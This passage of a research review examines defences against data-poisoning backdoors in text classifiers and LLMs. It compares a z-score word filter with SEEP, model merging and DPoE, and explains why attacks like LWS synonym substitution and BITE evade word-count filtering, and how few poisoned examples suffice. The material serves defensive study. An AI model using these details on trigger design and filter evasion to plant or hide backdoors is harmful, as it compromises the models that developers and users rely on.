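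The detection figures for the 5% and 10% poisoning rates may be unreliable. At each rate, the published FAR and FRR are identical for SST-2 and QNLI, although the datasets have little in common. This looks like a copying error. The ASR figures differ between the datasets, so the main finding doesn't depend on the duplicated figures.

The authors report in a footnote, without numbers, that the other two datasets showed the same trend in these supplementary tests. This is hard to believe for OLID at a 1% poisoning rate, because no word found only in the 119 or so poisoned texts could reach the usual cut-off. Even at 1%, the runs on SST-2 and QNLI used about 670 and 1,000 poisoned examples, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the filter would perform against attacks with a hundred or fewer.

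### Other features and other models

Pairs of adjacent words were a poor substitute for single words as the filter's feature. With pairs, BadNet's ASR was 100% on both SST-2 and QNLI, and Syntactic's was above 94%. The filter stopped only InsertSent, whose ASR was 3.5% on SST-2 and 5.2% on QNLI. This makes sense given where the triggers go. BadNet inserts "mb" at a random place in each text, so its neighbours keep changing and no single pair occurs often enough to get a high score, whereas the words in InsertSent's fixed sentence always have the same neighbours.

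Xuanli He and colleagues also tried deleting every text that either Z-Tree or Z-Token flagged, instead of running one filter after the other. This worked better for Syntactic on SST-2, reducing the ASR to 19.8%, not far above the floor. On QNLI it brought no such gain (21.3% against 19.1%) and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

They also trained BERT-large and the base and large versions of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on the data that Z-Seq had filtered. Against Syntactic on SST-2, these three models and BERT-base all had an ASR between 28.0% and 34.7%. On QNLI the ASR was 19.1% for BERT-base and 15.5% for BERT-large, but 60.3% for RoBERTa-base and 51.7% for RoBERTa-large.

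Z-Seq doesn't use the classifier, so its filtering shouldn't depend on which model is being trained. At its FAR of 0.5%, about 100 poisoned examples would have remained in QNLI, and RoBERTa apparently learned much more from them than BERT did. He and colleagues attributed this to RoBERTa's greater capability. Qi and colleagues had already suspected that stronger models might be easier to backdoor, after finding that BERT learned the Syntactic trigger better than an older type of network did. The large version of each model was slightly safer than the base version, so size alone doesn't explain the QNLI results. But a filter that leaves a few poisoned examples may protect one model well and another badly, so a developer who tests it on BERT can't assume that the result will hold for other models.

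## Later tests and other defences, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 filter faced its hardest test in *SEEP*, a 2024 paper in which the same five researchers presented a new defence. They wrote that existing methods, including their own filter, "fail to offer effective protection against several advanced backdoor attacks". They had added a fourth attack, LWS (learnable word substitution), to their usual three. In LWS, a trained program replaces words in a text, usually with synonyms, so that the combination of substitutes acts as the trigger.

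LWS is hard to detect by counting words because it spreads its signal over many words, most of which also appear in clean texts. For example, one substitute might appear in 40 poisoned reviews, all labelled negative, and in 200 clean reviews, half of them negative. Then 140 of the 240 reviews would be negative, and the word's z-score would be about 2.6, lower than that of many harmless words. A model can combine several weak cues in the same text, but the filter scores each word separately.

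The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of LWS when it poisoned 20% of the training data. The last column gives the share of poisoned examples that Z-defence failed to remove.

| Dataset | No defence | Z-defence | SEEP | Benign ASR | Missed by Z-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 29.4% | 22.4% | 81.5% |
| OLID | 94.4% | 94.4% | 76.9% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| AG News | 99.2% | 98.9% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
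| QNLI | 99.2% | 98.5% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 24.3% |

Z-defence hardly lowered the ASR anywhere, but the last column complicates the explanation. On QNLI the filter removed about three quarters of the poisoned examples, so some of the substitutes must have stood out after all. This may be because the program's choices are often odd. In one altered film review, it reasonably replaced "hits" with "touches", but it also replaced "it" with "sediment". A strange word that the program uses repeatedly is nearly as conspicuous as "mb". The roughly 4,900 poisoned examples that remained in QNLI were still enough for the attack to work.

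### How SEEP works

SEEP, short for "seed and propagation", looks at how a model learns the training examples instead of counting what is in them. The defender first trains a classifier on the poisoned data for three epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, the defender records the probability p that the model gives to each example's label and computes

1 / (1 − p).

An example's score is the average of this number over the epochs. Backdoored models tend to be overconfident about poisoned examples, since a trigger is easier to learn than the meaning of a text. The formula magnifies small differences in probability near certainty, so 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000. The 1% of examples with the highest scores become the seeds.

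In the second step, the defender finds the five nearest neighbours of each seed in the model's last hidden layer, where texts that the model treats alike lie close together. The defender adds these neighbours to the suspects, then adds their neighbours, and so on. The search stops when the newest suspects no longer resemble the seeds, according to a density estimate fitted to the seeds. The defender then deletes all the suspects and trains a new model.

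To check whether both steps were needed, He and colleagues deleted the same number of examples using confidence alone. That was enough for InsertSent, but with LWS the ASR was 95.6% on SST-2 and 48.8% on QNLI, compared with 29.4% and 15.6% for the full method. When they chose the seeds by plain probabilities instead of the formula, some clean examples were included and the search spread from them, so under LWS the method discarded 46.3% of the clean texts in SST-2 and 87.9% in QNLI.

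SEEP also lowered the ASR to 9.9% for the Syntactic attack on AG News, where Z-defence had performed worst. Against BadNet and InsertSent, the two methods were within three points of each other on every dataset, and Z-defence was sometimes slightly ahead.

On SST-2, SEEP missed 9.5% of the LWS examples, or about 1,280 texts, but the ASR was only seven points above the benign level. In a separate test, an attacker who poisoned just 1% of the same dataset, about 670 texts, reached an ASR of 83.9% against an undefended model. The number of leftover examples therefore can't be all that matters. SEEP probably misses the texts in which the trigger is weakest, because the model treats those most like clean ones, and they would also be the least useful for maintaining a backdoor.

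SEEP loses an advantage of the older method, because the defender has to train a model on the poisoned data before cleaning it. But the defender no longer has to guess whether the trigger will be a word or a grammatical path. SEEP's settings still depend on a known attack, because He and colleagues chose them in preliminary tests with BadNet on SST-2.

SEEP's use of a fixed 1% of the training data as seeds could also be a weakness when few examples are poisoned. In SST-2 that is about 670 examples, so if an attacker had planted only 250, more than 400 of the seeds would be clean. He and colleagues didn't test poisoning rates below 1%. At 1%, SEEP held the ASR of LWS to 26.3% on SST-2 and 29.6% on QNLI.

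### Why the published scores are hard to compare

BadNet's ASR on SST-2 with the DAN defence rose from 9.4% in the 2023 paper to 100% in *SEEP* because DAN could delete fewer examples in *SEEP*. Each paper allowed DAN to delete as many examples as the paper's own new method deleted.

In 2023 DAN was allowed to delete 22,557 examples, according to the dataset sizes that He and colleagues published. About 13,470 examples were poisoned, so DAN could wrongly delete some 9,000 clean ones and still delete every poisoned one. It missed 0.2% of the poisoned examples, fewer than 30. In the 2024 comparison, DAN was allowed to delete only 13,733 examples because SEEP deletes data more precisely. That limit was about 260 more than the number of poisoned examples. DAN missed 13.1% of the poisoned examples, nearly 1,800, and the backdoor survived intact.

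Each rule is defensible. Making every method delete the same number of examples prevents a method from scoring better just by discarding more data. But a rival's score then depends on how many examples the new method deletes, and a precise new method, which deletes few clean examples, makes its rivals look worse than an imprecise one would. DAN's failure in 2024 shows only that its ranking of poisoned examples isn't nearly perfect. It may still rank them well.

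A second problem with the 2024 figures for Z-defence is that they seem to come from the single-feature filters rather than Z-Seq, the default version in 2023. For BadNet, InsertSent and Syntactic on SST-2, *SEEP* gives ASRs of 9.4%, 3.0% and 37.3%. These are the same as the 2023 figures for single words, whereas Z-Seq had 9.0%, 3.4% and 29.7%. The detection rates for Syntactic on AG News match those of Z-Tree.

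Using Z-Seq's three figures instead would lower Z-defence's average on SST-2 from 36.6% to 34.7%, still far above SEEP's 12.3%, and the ranking would not change for the attacks they cover. No Z-Seq figure has been published for LWS, so it remains possible that using grammar and words together would have removed somewhat more of the poison.

### Merging models

Xuanli He and Qiongkai Xu also co-wrote a second comparison. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed cleaning a backdoored model by averaging its weights with those of other models that have the same architecture and do the same task. In their main test, they merged six models, one clean and five with different backdoors. All six had learned to classify film reviews, so the merged model could still do that, but each backdoor was present in only one of the six, and averaging largely removed it.

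On SST-2, the merged model's average ASR over five attacks was 23.1%, against 39.6% for Z-defence and a benign level of 18.4%. Most of the difference between the two defences comes from the LWS attack, without which the averages would be 20.8% and 25.4%. On QNLI, Z-defence was much better against the simple attacks, with an ASR of 4.8% for BadNet and 4.6% for InsertSent, compared with 21.3% and 28.9% for the merged model. These Z-defence figures repeat those in *SEEP*, so they aren't an independent replication.

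Arora and colleagues' new finding about the filter came from the fifth attack, BITE. BITE plants words that are already biased towards the target label, which is the sort of link a z-score measures, so Z-defence should work well against it. It did on AG News, where the ASR was 4.6%, close to the benign 3.9%, compared with 56.1% for an undefended model. On the other three datasets, Z-defence roughly halved the ASR at best and left it well above the benign level. On OLID, for example, the ASR was 63.1%, against a benign level of 30.7%.

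Arora and colleagues also tested LWS at lower poisoning rates. At 1%, the ASR with Z-defence was 80.0% on SST-2 and 93.3% on QNLI, each within about two points of the ASR with no defence. The unusually heavy poisoning in the main experiments therefore does not explain Z-defence's failure against LWS. Arora and colleagues too attribute the failure to the synonyms, which a search for outliers misses.

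Their broader objection is that Z-defence needs the training data and knowledge of the attack, which makes it impractical for someone who has downloaded a finished model from a public site and then learns that it has a backdoor. Z-defence clearly does need the training data, so it can't repair a model whose data is unavailable, but it serves a different purpose from merging, which can't identify the examples a developer should delete. The claim that it needs knowledge of the attack is only partly fair, since Z-Token can work without any knowledge of the trigger as long as the trigger leaves traces in single words.

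Merging depends on a supply of suitable models. With only one clean model to merge, the ASR on SST-2 was still 59.3% for BadNet and 66.1% for LWS. With three clean models trained on other collections of reviews, the rates fell to 13.1% and 36.9%.

This comparison also includes DAN, whose third reported score for BadNet on SST-2 is an ASR of 0.0%. Arora and colleagues used DAN at test time, as its designers intended, where it only has to flag triggered texts, not classify them.

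### Absorbing the shortcut instead of deleting data

In May 2023, the month He and colleagues first posted their paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented a similar view of backdoors in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. They call triggers "deliberately crafted shortcuts, or spurious correlations", and cite Gardner and colleagues among others. Their defence, DPoE (denoised product of experts), is very different from that of He and colleagues. It keeps all the training data and tries to stop the model from learning the shortcut.

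DPoE trains two models together. One is shallow, consisting of only the first few layers of a language model, and is good at picking up easy patterns and poor at much else. The other is the full-sized main model. For each text, the method combines the main model's probabilities p with the shallow model's probabilities b:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + β log b)

The softmax rescales the results to add up to 1, and β sets how much weight the shallow model gets. Training updates both models using the errors of the combined prediction.

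Suppose β is 1 and a review contains "mb" with the label "negative". If the shallow model has already learned the trigger and gives "negative" a probability of 0.99, the combined prediction is 0.99 even when the main model gives each label 0.5. This leaves so little error that the main model learns almost nothing from the review. When the shallow model gives each label 0.5 for an ordinary review, the combined prediction is the same as the main model's, so the main model has to learn the task. After training, the developer discards the shallow model.

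The wrong labels in a dirty-label attack, such as praise labelled "negative", can also confuse the main model. Liu and colleagues tried four standard remedies for noisy labels. With one of them, R-Drop, which penalises a model for giving inconsistent outputs when random parts of it are switched off, the ASR on SST-2 was 6.1% for BadNet, 12.6% for InsertSent and 23.0% for Syntactic. All three were below the rates for a model trained on clean data (11.2%, 21.9% and 25.2%), and accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. DPoE also worked when one training set mixed the three triggers, with an ASR of 12.7%. Results were similar with Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than BERT.

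These numbers can't be compared directly with those for Z-defence. Liu and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the data for BadNet and InsertSent, their benign rates differ a good deal from those of He and colleagues, and neither group tested the other's method. The most suggestive comparison is the Syntactic attack on AG News, for which both groups used a 20% poisoning rate. The ASR was 99.5% with Z-Seq and between 0.1% and 15.2% with the four versions of DPoE.

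DPoE's advantage is that defenders don't have to specify in advance what the shortcut looks like. It treats anything the shallow model can easily learn as a shortcut, whether that is a word, a sentence or a grammatical structure. Liu and colleagues didn't test DPoE against LWS, which would be an interesting case because He and colleagues suspect that a model needs longer to learn its triggers. The shallow model might not learn them soon enough to stop the main model from learning them too.

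### The idea in more recent research

No one seems to have published a stand-alone critique of the 2023 paper. Later papers mainly cite it or use it as a baseline, and He and Xu co-wrote both of the comparisons that tested its defence against new attacks.

Other researchers have given some support to the 2023 paper's idea that backdoor triggers are spurious correlations. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how changes in data relate to safety problems, states the link formally. In the poisoned training data, the probability of the target label given the trigger is 1, while in the real world the trigger should have no effect on the label. A trigger therefore meets the survey's definition of a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label changes between training and use.

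The survey credits He and colleagues with explicitly proposing this connection, and says that only a few studies have explored it. One of the others first trains a biased model to capture the spurious feature, then a clean model to learn what is independent of it, much as DPoE does. The survey says such methods may hold "significant potential" as triggers become more varied and harder to see. This is a conjecture drawn from the survey's definitions, without experiments, but its definition of a spurious feature helps explain LWS. A pattern of substituted words fits that definition even if no single word does. LWS therefore refutes the assumption that simple features will reveal the trigger, but it does not refute the more general claim about spurious correlation.

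In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also use counting, as one of six measurements for filtering collections of images paired with text before any model trains on them. They measure how often a short stretch of text recurs in the whole collection. They argue that a small set of poisoned examples can affect a model only if the examples repeat some pattern often enough and push the model consistently enough, so an attacker can't hide these properties completely without weakening the attack. Clean captions also repeat phrases, so the filter looks for examples that rank as suspicious on several measurements at once, such as those that share a common phrase but have otherwise unrelated pictures.

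Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It sets how much to delete for each dataset instead of using a fixed cut-off like the 2023 paper's 18 standard deviations. Li and colleagues report that it can still fail when attackers design their examples to evade it, and that it deletes data from datasets that contain no poison.

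Tests on large language models give a reason to be interested in defences that work on the data. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found none that worked well against both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Two reduced the average ASR of dirty-label attacks to about 16% or 17% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. A third did better against clean-label attacks (30.6%) than dirty-label ones (91.7%). The fourth was mediocre against both.

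Zeng and colleagues trace this to differences inside the models. They split a poisoned model's internal activity into thousands of features and examined the 60 that contributed most to a backdoor triggered by a rare word. In the dirty-label case, 35 of these features became active mainly when the poisoned model processed the trigger. In the clean-label case only 10 did, and most of the rest also contributed to the model's normal processing, which makes them harder to isolate.

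The two kinds of attack look more alike in the training data. If a rare word appears only in texts with the target label, its z-score is the same whether the attacker changed those labels or left them as they were. A filter that counts how often words appear with each label could in principle treat both attacks equally, but Zeng and colleagues did not include Z-defence among the four defences they tested.

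The number of poisoned examples is a more serious obstacle. *SEEP* and the merging study mostly poisoned a fifth of the data, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The researchers call for defences that still work when datasets grow but the number of poisoned examples doesn't. The z-score filter, whose cut-off rises with the amount of data, gets worse at finding poisoned examples under those conditions.

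A chatbot's training examples also have no labels to count. A developer could create some by sorting the responses into "complied" and "refused", but the result would then depend on which examples the trigger was compared against. Suppose that 100,000 examples include 250 harmful requests with the trigger, all answered, and 250 without it, all refused. Nearly every response in the whole set complies, so the trigger's z-score, measured against the actual rate of compliance, is only about 0.8. Among the 500 harmful requests alone, half of the responses comply and the z-score is 15.8, which is far above what chance would give an ordinary word but still below a cut-off of 18 standard deviations.
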